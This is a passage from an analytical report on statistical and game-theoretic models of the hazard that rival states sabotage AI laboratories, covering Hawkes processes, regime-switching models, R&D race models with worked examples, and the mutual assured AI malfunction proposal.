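where r measures how much of the attacker's means each event has used up, and fades as the attacker rebuilds them. If r starts at ln 2, about 0.69, each attack at first halves the rate that would otherwise apply. Two attacks in quick succession cut it to a quarter.

An attack can both provoke retaliation and exhaust the attacker, and the data may not be enough to measure each effect separately. *Modeling Animal Communication Using Multivariate Hawkes Processes* notes that the two effects are hard to separate when both are strong, and its model allows each type of event either to excite or to inhibit another type, but not both. This restriction matters less for two rivals, because an attack by A can inhibit A's later attacks by using up A's means and still excite attacks by B.

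A disruption can also lower the hazard by slowing AI progress. If the background rate already depends on c, it includes this effect, and adding an inhibition term would count it twice. With the same tenfold rise, a six-month stoppage halfway through leaves the rate in month 18 at 1.6% a month instead of 2.8%, although the total risk over the longer takeoff is still higher.

### Hawkes models of cyberattacks

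Of the well-studied types of event, cyberattacks are the most similar to sabotage against AI laboratories, and they come in bursts. Callegaro and colleagues attribute this to attackers rushing to use newly discovered weaknesses and to malicious software spreading between connected systems. They cite one study that found contagion in threats to internet services, and another that found Hawkes models more realistic than Poisson models for data breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit. The parameters of their simulated example imply a branching ratio of 0.6, but these are illustrative and were not estimated from attack data.

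Some of the clustering comes from outside triggers. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) includes the publication of software vulnerabilities as a separate source of attacks. This matters for AI because Claude Mythos's arrival coincided with a surge in disclosed vulnerabilities. If a hundred new disclosures lead to twenty attacks, a model that omits disclosures may treat the attacks as having triggered each other. Its estimate of n would then be too high and its estimate of μ too low, so it would understate the chance of a first attack.

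The data make this hard to check. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse doesn't record whether a hacker used a software vulnerability. The VERIS Community database covers more types of attack but links few attacks to a specific vulnerability.

A Hawkes process also describes only the total number of incidents and ignores how infection spreads between connected systems, as *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) points out. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) therefore follows one outbreak over a limited period with an epidemic model, in which the hazard depends on how many systems are currently infected. An epidemic model would suit a single piece of malware moving through several AI data centres, while a Hawkes process would suit a series of separate decisions to attack.

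### Hawkes models of political violence

Researchers have also fitted Hawkes processes to gang retaliation, terrorist attacks in Indonesia from 1994 to 2007, and civilian deaths in Iraq, according to *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013). *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism* (Jun and Cook, 2022) lists further studies of Southeast Asia and South America.

*Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (Lambe, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful example for a model of two rivals. It studies terrorist attacks on either side of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan from January 2018 to June 2021. The Afghan provinces of Kabul and Nangarhar together averaged 0.86 attacks a day, and the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa averaged 0.48, for a total of about 1,700 attacks. The model let the background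 rate on each side change over time, so that long-term trends would not be counted as excitation.

| Place of the first attack | Place of the attacks it triggers | Average number directly triggered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan provinces | Afghan provinces | 0.238 | 0.027 |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 0.080 | 0.028 |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Afghan provinces | 0.438 | 0.172 |
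| Afghan provinces | Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 0.147 | 0.049 |

The largest eigenvalue is 0.42, well below 1. These values imply that an attack on the Afghan side led to about 1.7 attacks in total, including itself, and one on the Pakistani side to about 1.9. Attacks triggered others on the same side within hours, but took about a month on average to trigger any across the border. A single kernel for all attacks could not capture this difference in timing. Lambe and colleagues suggest it arises because groups coordinate attacks within a region in advance, while retaliation across the border takes longer.

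The estimates describe armed groups that attacked almost daily, while sabotage between states is rarer and needs approval from leaders who may fear a wider war. These estimates don't transfer well even between terrorist campaigns. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that the background rate, the strength of excitation and its rate of decay vary between regions and may also change over time.

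Smaller datasets give much less precise estimates. In *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, Diouane and Silver (2026) grouped 200 shootings from 1966 to 2024 by whether the attacker died at the scene. Their largest estimate is that a shooting whose attacker survived triggered an average of 0.34 shootings in which the attacker died (95% interval 0.09 to 0.81). They estimate that a shooting in which the attacker died triggered an average of 0.14 more of the same type (0.01 to 0.53).

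Diouane and Silver say they are studying whether one attacker's fate influences another's, not whether shootings are contagious. One earlier study found a contagion effect that lasted about two weeks, but others using the same data found none. Clusters can also come from a background rate that rises for a while, and Hawkes showed that some standard statistics cannot distinguish this from self-excitation. A record of AI disruptions would probably hold far fewer than 200 events, so it could hardly settle either question alone.

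### Does AI progress excite a response?

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, came closer to testing the link between AI progress and reactions to it. They modelled American AI patent publications in eight fields as a Hawkes process and measured the public's response by Google searches for 20 terms, such as "deepfake" and "AI regulation". They held back the final year of the 2014 to 2023 data to test the forecasts.

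Rafe and Das selected a model with a link from patents to searches and none in the other direction. Adding a link from searches back to patents made the patent forecasts worse. But removing the link from patents to searches left the error in predicting searches unchanged and barely affected the patent forecasts. They also tested each month of 2022 for a sudden shift in the relationship. The strongest apparent break came in February, when no major AI milestone occurred, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh of the twelve.

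This is weak evidence about disruption by rivals. A patent can appear long after the work behind it, and a Google search shows curiosity more often than fear. Officials who might order sabotage have other sources of information and other reasons to act. The study does show how a modeller could test the assumption that μ rises with c, by fitting the model with and without the link and comparing how well each version predicts events not used in the fitting.

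## Let the hazard jump between calm and crisis: regime-switching models

Disruptions can also cluster because a lasting condition makes all of them more likely. During a long standoff over Taiwan, for example, sabotage, supply cut-offs and military clashes might all become more frequent, even if none of them provoked the others. A regime-switching model represents such conditions as a few regimes, each with its own hazard rate, so the hazard jumps when the regime changes.

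### Two regimes and the rates between them

Regime-switching models became well known through Hamilton's (1989) *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. Hamilton assumed that the US economy's growth rate occasionally jumps between two values, and inferred the unobserved jumps from output data. The shift from positive to negative growth recurred throughout the postwar period, and Hamilton suggested using it as an objective definition of a recession.

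For events, the equivalent is a Poisson process whose rate depends on the current regime. *Markov-Modulated Hawkes Processes for Sporadic and Bursty Event Occurrences* (2019) credits this model, the Markov-modulated Poisson process, to Fischer and Meier-Hellstern. With two regimes it has four parameters: the hazard in calm, the hazard in crisis, the rate of entering a crisis (r_in) and the rate of leaving one (r_out). In the long run, the share of time in crisis is

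s = r_in / (r_in + r_out),

and the average hazard is

(1 − s) · λ_calm + s · λ_crisis.

In this illustration, the hazard is 0.2% a month in calm and 10% in crisis, and the exit rate from crisis is 20% a month. A crisis then lasts five months and brings 0.5 disruptions on average, though two-thirds of crises end without any. The table compares two rates of entry into crisis.

| Entry rate per month | Share of time in crisis | Average hazard per month | Chance of a disruption in 24 months, starting in calm | Same chance, starting in crisis |
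|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 1.1% | 16% | 43% |
| 8% | 29% | 3.0% | 40% | 57% |

These averages apply only if disruptions can recur. If the first disruption ended the run, the surviving runs would be mostly those that had avoided long crises. Their average hazard would settle at 0.8% a month where the recurrent average is 1.1%, and at 2.4% where it is 3.0%.

Using the average hazard in 1 − e^(−H) also overstates the chance of a first disruption, because the path of the hazard is random. At the lower entry rate, this method gives 23% over 24 months. The correct figure is 19% if the chance of starting in crisis equals the long-run share of time spent in crisis (9%), and 16% if the period starts in calm.

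### Where capability can enter

Hamilton kept the chances of switching constant. According to EViews' *User’s Guide*, the manual for a statistics package, Diebold, Lee and Weinbach (1994) and Filardo (1994) instead used two-regime models in which these chances vary over time through a logistic function. The function's input can be any observed variable, including the capability index c. For example,

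monthly chance of entering a crisis = 1 / (1 + e^(3.89 − 1.45c))

rises from 2% at c = 0 to 8% at c = 1. The logistic form keeps a probability between 0 and 1. A rate in continuous time only has to be positive, so 2% × 4^c would serve as well and gives nearly the same values.

Suppose the entry rate is 2% × 4^c and c rises linearly over a 24-month takeoff that starts in calm. The chance of at least one disruption is then 25%, compared with 16% if the entry rate stays at 2%. About a quarter of takeoffs would be in crisis at the end. This is below the long-run share of 29% for an entry rate of 8%, because the share takes several months to adjust when the rate changes.

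Capability could equally change one of the other three parameters. In the table, each change on its own raises the long-run average hazard from 1.1% to 3.0% a month. All the values are illustrative, and each new value applies for the whole 24 months.

| Parameter that changes | Change in monthly rate | Chance of a disruption in 24 months, starting in calm | Expected disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
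| None | None | 16% | 0.22 |
| Hazard in calm | 0.2% to 2.3% | 48% | 0.69 |
| Hazard in crisis | 10% to 31% | 27% | 0.59 |
| Entry rate | 2% to 8% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Exit rate | 20% to 5% | 24% | 0.39 |

The same long-run average is therefore compatible with a chance anywhere from 24% to 48%, so the modeller needs a reason to choose one parameter over another.

A modeller who raises the hazard in calm periods assumes that more capable AI makes rivals more likely to attack even when relations are ordinary, perhaps because covert sabotage becomes easier. Raising the hazard in crises means assuming that crises become more dangerous but no more common, for instance because AI gives each side better weapons or more valuable targets. Raising the crisis hazard adds a lot to the expected number of disruptions but less to the chance of a first one, since most 24-month periods contain little or no crisis.

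Raising the entry rate assumes that AI progress starts crises, as when a new model alarms a rival government. If each advance causes alarm, the entry rate should depend on how fast c grows as well as on its level, like a step hazard. A takeoff twice as fast would then start about as many crises, but more of them would still be under way when the takeoff ended.

Lowering the exit rate assumes that AI makes crises harder to settle. Cotton-Barratt's argument about unenforceable promises applies here, because a rival that doubts the leader's word has less reason to stand down. Lowering the rate has a modest effect over 24 months only because the example starts in calm. If it starts in crisis, cutting the exit rate to 5% raises the chance of a disruption from 43% to 70%.

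### Working out which regime applies

A modeller can define regimes by a rule. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) assigns each conflict to one of four states based on deaths in the current and previous months. This rule is simple, but it can't detect a crisis until someone has died.

The alternative is to treat the regime as hidden and infer it from events. In the example with the lower entry rate, an analyst who has seen no data should put the chance of being in crisis at 9%. Crises produce five-sixths of all disruptions, so one disruption raises that probability to 83% and the expected hazard to 8.4% a month. If six months then pass without another disruption, the probability of being in crisis falls to 22%.

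An event raises the analyst's expected rate only because it reveals a condition that was probably there already. The event itself causes nothing, but the pattern looks just like self-excitation to the analyst because the expected rate jumps after the event and then fades.

*Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (2021) infers hidden states of civil conflicts from weekly battle deaths to study how ceasefires affect the conflict itself, not just the death count. A similar model could test whether agreements between AI rivals shorten crises, if there were enough cases to study.

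### Hidden crisis or chain reaction?

A cluster can therefore come from a hidden condition or, as in a Hawkes process, from the events themselves. Preventing one attack in a Hawkes process also prevents the attacks it would have triggered, but in a regime-switching model the rest of the cluster remains just as likely.

The two can be very hard to tell apart. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, build on an example by Hawkes in which both have exactly the same average rate and the same covariances between event counts at different times. When no event triggers another, the Hawkes process that matches a hidden two-regime model has a branching ratio of

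n = 1 − 1/√F, where F = 1 + 2V / (κ · m).

Here m and V are the mean and variance of the hazard, and κ is the sum of the entry and exit rates. With the lower entry rate in the example, F is 1.66 and n is 0.22. An analyst relying on averages and covariances could conclude that each disruption directly triggers 0.22 more, when the true number is zero. The error grows when regimes last longer. Jung and Lee give a case with no self-excitation in which the apparent branching ratio is 0.94.

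With two rivals, the mistake can also make one side's attacks seem to provoke the other's. This can happen when both react to the same crisis but one acts sooner, so its attacks tend to come first. Jung and Lee simulated this with about 676,000 events per run. In standard Hawkes fits, each event on the faster side appeared to trigger 0.21 to 0.29 events on the slower side, although the true figure was zero. The estimate was 0.002 in a model that included the hidden signal.

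Jung and Lee tried to distinguish their hidden-signal model from a matching Hawkes process with a statistic based on how often events bunch together in threes, which should be zero for the hidden-signal model and positive for the Hawkes process. The test detected the Hawkes process in 23% of records with about 4,000 events and 69% of those with about 16,000. When the hidden signal was weaker, it detected the process less than half the time, even with about 260,000 events. The test also requires the hidden signal to spend equal time in its high and low states, so it would not work for crises that are rarer than calm periods.

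Direct evidence about the hidden condition would help more. In Jung and Lee's calculations, adding a second series that tracks the hidden signal cut the spurious effect of the faster side on the slower from 0.59 to 0.15 when the series was fairly precise, and to 0.02 when it was ten times more precise. The series must not react to the events being studied, which rules out newspaper-based measures such as the Geopolitical Risk Index, because a reported act of sabotage raises the index. Intelligence that a government had approved a sabotage campaign before the first attack would be stronger evidence for a hidden crisis. Evidence that officials ordered an attack in reply to an earlier one would instead favour a Hawkes process.

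An analyst can also fit both explanations and compare them. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, did this for temporary bursts of activity, which can come from a branching ratio that rises above 1 for a while or from a surge in outside causes. When the data were sufficient to distinguish the two, the method misclassified simulated outside surges as self-excitation less than 1% of the time. But this error could return if the model assumed the wrong delay between an event and the events it triggers.

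### Models that combine the two

Hidden regimes and self-excitation may operate at once. In *A Markov switching discrete-time Hawkes process*, Bonnet and Robin (2025) let the background rate depend on a hidden regime while each event still excites later ones. They fitted the model to 1,555 overnight recordings of bat calls, where the regimes might correspond to bats passing through and bats hunting. After a penalty for extra parameters, the combined model fitted best for 1,144 recordings, a plain Hawkes process for 353, a constant rate for 34 and hidden regimes alone for 24. In one recording, the model with regimes alone had to switch back and forth many times to reproduce short bursts of calls. Similar switching in a fitted model of disruptions would be a sign that the model is missing self-excitation.

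Peng, Hu and Swartz (2026), in *Modeling Event Dynamics by Self-Exciting Processes with Random Memory*, combine the ideas differently. In their model, each event starts a "hot" regime with its own rate:

λ(t) = λ₁ if the last event was at most τ ago, and λ₀ otherwise.

The duration τ is random and hidden, so an observer sees when a hot period begins but not when it ends. Another event during the hot period restarts the timer. This only prolongs the hot period, whereas in a Hawkes process the effects of several events add up. With constant λ₀ and λ₁, the rate can never exceed λ₁, so the process cannot escalate without limit.

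In football, one corner kick often leads quickly to another. Peng and his co-authors applied the model to corners in 233 matches from the 2019 Chinese Super League season. They estimated that the hot period lasted about two minutes on average and roughly doubled the rate of corners. Seasons simulated from the model had similar numbers and clusters of corners to the real season, but the model had been fitted to that same season's data.

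This model suits disruptions where the crisis begins with an attack. Suppose the rates are again 0.2% and 10% a month and each hot period lasts five months unless another attack extends it. An attack then has a 39% chance of being followed by another before the hot period ends. But a 24-month period that starts in calm has only a 4.7% chance of any disruption, compared with 16% in the regime-switching example, because no crisis can begin without an attack. If AI progress can start a crisis by itself, the model needs a second way into the hot regime, at a rate that depends on c.

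### Testing hidden regimes on real conflicts

In *Hidden Markov models for the activity profile of terrorist groups*, Raghavan, Galstyan and Tartakovsky (2013) compared a regime-switching model with a self-exciting one. Their main dataset covers 604 attacks by FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, from 1998 to 2006. Their regime-switching model had two hidden regimes, active and inactive, and could switch between them only every 15 days. The chance of at least one attack on a given day was about 9% in the inactive regime and 36% in the active one. The model classed 46 of the 219 fifteen-day periods as active.

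The attacks were clearly clustered over the whole nine years, but not within either regime. Raghavan and his co-authors take this as a sign that changes of regime can explain the clustering. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they used the attacks themselves to identify the regimes, and sorting busy periods from quiet ones removes some clustering whatever its cause.

Their prediction test is more informative. They trained each model on the gaps between past days with attacks and used it to predict the next gap, then repeated the test on attacks in Indonesia and Timor-Leste. The error score is the average of |actual − predicted| / (actual + predicted), so a prediction of twice the actual gap scores 33%.

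| Dataset | Gaps used for training | Error, regime-switching model | Error, self-exciting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARC | 100 | 53% | 46% |
| FARC | 200 | 36% | 40% |
| FARC | 300 | 37% | 40% |
| Indonesia and Timor-Leste | 100 | 43% | 46% |
| Indonesia and Timor-Leste | 200 | 34% | 43% |

The regime-switching model usually predicted better, but it did worse on FARC when it was fitted to only 100 gaps. Even its best scores correspond to errors of roughly a factor of two. The self-exciting model fitted the Indonesian data better but predicted them less well, so a good fit to past events doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

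Raghavan and his co-authors suggest that a model with hidden regimes suits the FARC data because FARC is a single organisation, while the Indonesian data combine several groups with different aims and abilities. By the same reasoning, such a model may work better for one rival's sabotage campaign than for a list of disruptions from every source.

Results for currency crises are also mixed. Abiad (2003), in *Early Warning Systems*, fitted regime-switching models to each country in the Asian financial crisis, using data from 1972 to 1999. These models signalled crises better than standard warning systems and gave fewer false alarms. But Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2009), in *Early Warning Systems*, found that a panel logit, which estimates the chance of a crisis directly from observed indicators across countries, predicted better than regime-switching models. Forward-looking indicators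 improved the forecasts further. If good indicators of tension between AI rivals exist, letting the hazard depend on them directly may therefore work better than inferring a hidden regime.

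## Derive the hazard from a race in which rivals can sabotage each other

A hazard fitted to past events summarises decisions that people made under the policies of the time, and those decisions may change when the policies do. Suppose the record shows rivals sabotaging a leading laboratory at a rate of 2% a month, and the laboratory then hardens its sites so that each attack does half as much damage. Rivals now have less reason to attack, so the rate should fall too, but a modeller using the fitted hazard would halve the damage and leave the rate at 2%. If the victim's government instead stopped threatening retaliation, the rate should rise, and the fitted hazard would miss that too. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

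A race model avoids this problem because its inputs are the reasons for attacking: how fast each side progresses, what winning is worth, how much an attack slows the victim, and what the attacker loses by attacking, including through retaliation. The attack rate changes when any of these inputs changes. The model needs only this rate and an effect size, here the share of the victim's speed that an attack removes, so it doesn't have to describe how anyone carries out an attack.

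### Races and sabotage in economics

Economists developed the racing half of such a model in the 1980s to study research and development. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players racing for a prize. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour in the first stage at most. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about technical progress. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both efforts rise as the gap narrows. If AI follows this pattern, progress is faster when the race is close, which matters for any hazard that depends on speed.

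Neither abstract mentions sabotage, which entered economics through the study of contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, credit Dye and Lazear with introducing it. Lazear was writing about workers, and counted any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. In the survey's general model, a contestant's expected payoff is

w + p(e, s) · Δw − c(e, s).

Here w is the loser's prize, Δw is the extra value of winning, and p is the contestant's chance of winning, which depends on everyone's productive effort, e, and sabotage, s. The cost c includes carrying out the sabotage, hiding it and any punishment if it is discovered.

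Chowdhury and Gürtler report that most sabotage targets the most able contestant and that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. In AI, fear of sabotage could therefore slow a leader before anyone attacks, and this effect would not appear in a count of attacks. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments and sport, because people rarely record sabotage elsewhere.

### What a laggard gains from one strike

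A small example shows how the motive for sabotage depends on the gap. The leader finishes at a rate of 10% a month, the laggard finishes at x times that rate, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 1. All the numbers are illustrative. The laggard's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate, x/(1 + x). If a strike permanently halves the leader's rate, the chance rises to x/(0.5 + x), so the laggard gains

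x/(x + 0.5) − x/(x + 1) = 0.5x / ((x + 0.5)(x + 1)).

If the strike stops the leader permanently, the laggard is certain to win eventually and gains 1/(1 + x). If it stops the leader for six months, the laggard wins if it finishes in that time, and otherwise the race resumes as before. The laggard's gain is then (1 − e^(−0.6x))/(1 + x).

| Laggard's speed relative to the leader's (x) | Chance of winning without a strike | Gain if the strike halves the leader's speed | Gain if it stops the leader for six months | Gain if it stops the leader for good |
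|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.909 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.667 |
| 0.71 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.203 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.226 | 0.500 |

Permanently stopping the leader gives the largest gain to the laggard furthest behind, which had almost no chance otherwise. Halving the leader's speed helps that laggard much less, because the leader is still far faster. The gain from halving is largest when the laggard is about 71% as fast as the leader. A six-month stop helps most when the two are equally fast, because only a fast laggard can use the time to finish.

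The link between lead and hazard therefore depends on how much of the leader's speed a strike removes. If it removes a share f, the laggard gains most when its own speed is x = √(1 − f) times the leader's, which is about a third for a strike that removes 90%. The S-shaped curve used earlier, in which the hazard always rises with the perceived lead, suits strikes that end a programme. If strikes only slow the programme, the hazard should eventually fall as the lead grows.

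The leader can also sabotage the laggard. Halving the laggard's speed raises the leader's chance of winning by x/((x + 2)(x + 1)), which is 0.076 at x = 0.2 and 0.167 at equal speeds. The leader's motive therefore grows as the laggard catches up, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly.

Adding competitors weakens the motive for sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, because harming one rival also helps all the others. With two laggards at x = 0.2 instead of one, a strike that halves the leader's speed gains the attacker 0.079 rather than 0.119. The other laggard gains just as much without carrying out the strike, so each would prefer the other to act. A model with only the United States and China leaves out this free-riding.

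Retaliation can remove the gain altogether. If the leader responds at once by halving the laggard's speed, the ratio of speeds returns to x. If φ is the chance of such a response, the expected gain before subtracting the cost of the strike falls to (1 − φ) times its original value. φ will be low if the leader can't tell who attacked.

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate the error in the opening example. Suppose x is 0.2, the original strikes halved the leader's speed, and hardening limits the loss to a quarter of that speed. The laggard's gain falls from 0.119 to 0.044. If the rate of strikes is proportional to the gain, the rate drops from 2% a month to 0.74%. Hardening then reduces the expected damage by 82%, but the fitted hazard would predict a reduction of only 50%.

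### Solving for the hazard at each gap

In a longer race the gap changes, and a rival can wait for a better moment. A dynamic model therefore needs a state, which records everything that affects the players' decisions. In this example, country A has m stages of research left and country B has n, so B is behind when n > m. Each completes a stage at a rate of 20% a month. B can also strike once, permanently slowing A's research. B's leaders consider striking at a rate ρ of 20% a month. Each time, the cost K of striking is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, where 1 is the value of the prize.

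The value function V(m, n) is B's expected payoff from a given state onwards if it chooses well. W(m, n) is its expected payoff after striking, so the gain from a strike is G = W − V, and B strikes when G is greater than K. The expected changes in B's payoff must balance:

0.2 · [V(m − 1, n) − V(m, n)] + 0.2 · [V(m, n − 1) − V(m, n)] + ρ · E[max(G − K, 0)] = 0.

The terms cover A completing a stage, B completing a stage, and B striking when the cost K is below the gain G. With these costs, the last term equals ρG²/2, and the sabotage hazard, ρ · P(K < G), equals ρG. This hazard has the same form as the earlier one based on the perceived lead, except that the race now determines the gain.

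Neither side moves backwards, so the modeller can solve the states in reverse, starting from the finish. V, B's chance of winning, is 1 when B has no stages left and 0 when A has none. With one stage left each, a strike that halves A's speed raises B's chance of winning to 2/3, so B's gain from striking is G = 2/3 − V. The equation becomes V = 0.5 + G²/4, which gives G = 0.160 and a hazard of 3.2% a month. G is slightly smaller than the 0.167 in the table above because striking now means giving up the chance to strike later with a smaller downside. The modeller can solve the other states in the same way.

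| Stages A has left | Stages B is behind | Monthly hazard if a strike halves A's speed | Monthly hazard if a strike stops A for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5% | 14.4% |

If a strike only halves A's speed, the hazard is highest when B is one stage behind, and it falls as A approaches the finish. Even at half speed, a leader with one stage left will probably win, so B does better to strike earlier. If a strike stops A for good, the hazard rises as the gap widens and as A nears the finish. A last-minute attack is therefore rational only if the attacker can stop the leader, or believes it can.

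If A can strike as well, B's equation needs another term, the rate of A's strikes multiplied by B's loss from each strike. A has an equation of the same kind, and the modeller has to solve the two together at each state. There may be more than one solution. If strikes destroy completed stages, the race can go backwards, so there is no fixed order in which to solve the states. A computer can instead start from guesses and update every value repeatedly until none changes. The modeller should try several starting guesses, since they may lead to different solutions.

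### When both sides prefer to strike

If a strike lowers the attacker's own payoff by a small enough amount, each side may want to strike regardless of what the other does. The table shows a country's payoff when two equally fast countries decide once, at the same time, whether to strike. A strike halves the victim's speed and lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
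|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Country strikes | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Striking is better by 0.07 whether or not the rival strikes, so both countries strike and each gets 0.40 instead of 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it disappears if a strike costs more than 1/6.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and reduces stability. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes cumulative shared risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

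The result on repetition is surprising, because repeated play often makes cooperation easier. If the game in the table repeated indefinitely and one strike ended cooperation permanently, neither country would strike as long as both gave the next round at least 0.4 times the weight of the current one. But a race with a decisive winner may have no next round. If each round has a 70% chance of being the last, the weight on the next is at most 0.3, which is too low to sustain cooperation.

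If sabotage is literally a dominant strategy, a country strikes at every opportunity, so the hazard equals ρ whatever the size of the gap. This is hard to reconcile with what governments appear to be doing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, asks why we do not yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Strikes may be secret, or governments may think the prize too distant or retaliation too damaging. A modeller using Root's game has to choose among these explanations, because they imply different hazards later in the takeoff.

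### Models with a shared disaster but no sabotage

Most other formal models of the AI race leave out sabotage. Their players choose how fast to go, and the danger is a disaster that harms everyone, usually a loss of control over AI. These models can help predict the leader's speed, an input to the sabotage hazard, but their risk figures are not rates of sabotage.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Both have the same information, and exactly one develops AGI. They are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived cost of going faster. When the cost is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable.

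In contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger disaster does nothing to slow a race already under way. A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of deploying AGI first, S the value of coming second, q the chance of disaster and D its cost to each player. The leader expects (1 − q)V − qD and the follower expects (1 − q)S − qD. The advantage of being first is the difference,

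(1 − q)(V − S),

and D has cancelled out. If V is 10, S is 0, q is 20% and D is 50, the leader expects −2 and the follower −10. Each would rather deploy first, even though both expect to lose. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −12 and −20 and leaves the difference at 8.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and shows that this region widens as D grows. D cancels out of the choice only if the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. If holding back could persuade the rival to hold back too, D would affect the choice again. Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing, because the countries in their model choose before the race has begun.

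A cost that falls only on whoever deploys does not cancel out. Tan finds that private liability of 2D, the combined loss of both players, eliminates the suicide region, as does sharing enough of the winner's prize. A credible threat to sabotage whichever country races ahead would work rather like liability, although Tan's model does not include one.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a less bleak conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whose hazard depends on how far the more capable firm has outrun a safety threshold. The state consists of both firms' capabilities and the threshold. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time, and its profit at each moment is

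e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is greater than β. A firm profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both profit if they advance together. The authors look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state and neither could do better by changing its own.

When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but firms that start tied at the safety threshold cannot sustain joint restraint in equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing remains one. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety to advance or its rival to catch up. Tied firms that have reached the threshold advance along it.

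They construct the pacing strategy for cases in which

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here g is the speed at which safety advances, and λ_eff is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if they keep pace with safety. Keeping pace is then worth more to the two firms if the effective hazard is at least 2% a year. Even above that level, both equilibria can exist at once, because a firm gains no safety by pausing if it expects its rival to push the frontier forward anyway.

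Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its internal models until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines slow detection in a related model, where danger comes only from advancing the technology and a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains from going further, both stop by a definite level of technology. If detection is slow enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection isn't always better, because when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

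*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The gap between them matters most. If they are nearly level and fear each other more than a disaster, both race. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. If both fear a loss of control enough, both pause. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance that racing leads to catastrophe through loss of control.

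The number of competitors also affects the shared danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Extra competitors discourage sabotage in Konrad's contests, so having more firms could reduce the hazard from sabotage while increasing the danger from AGI itself.

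### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most debated proposal about sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in retaliation. Under MAIM, states would avoid aggressive bids for sole control of the most powerful AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project first. Those rivals could escalate from limited, covert interference to open attack. IAPS sets out premises for such deterrence, and Delaney assigns probabilities to them.

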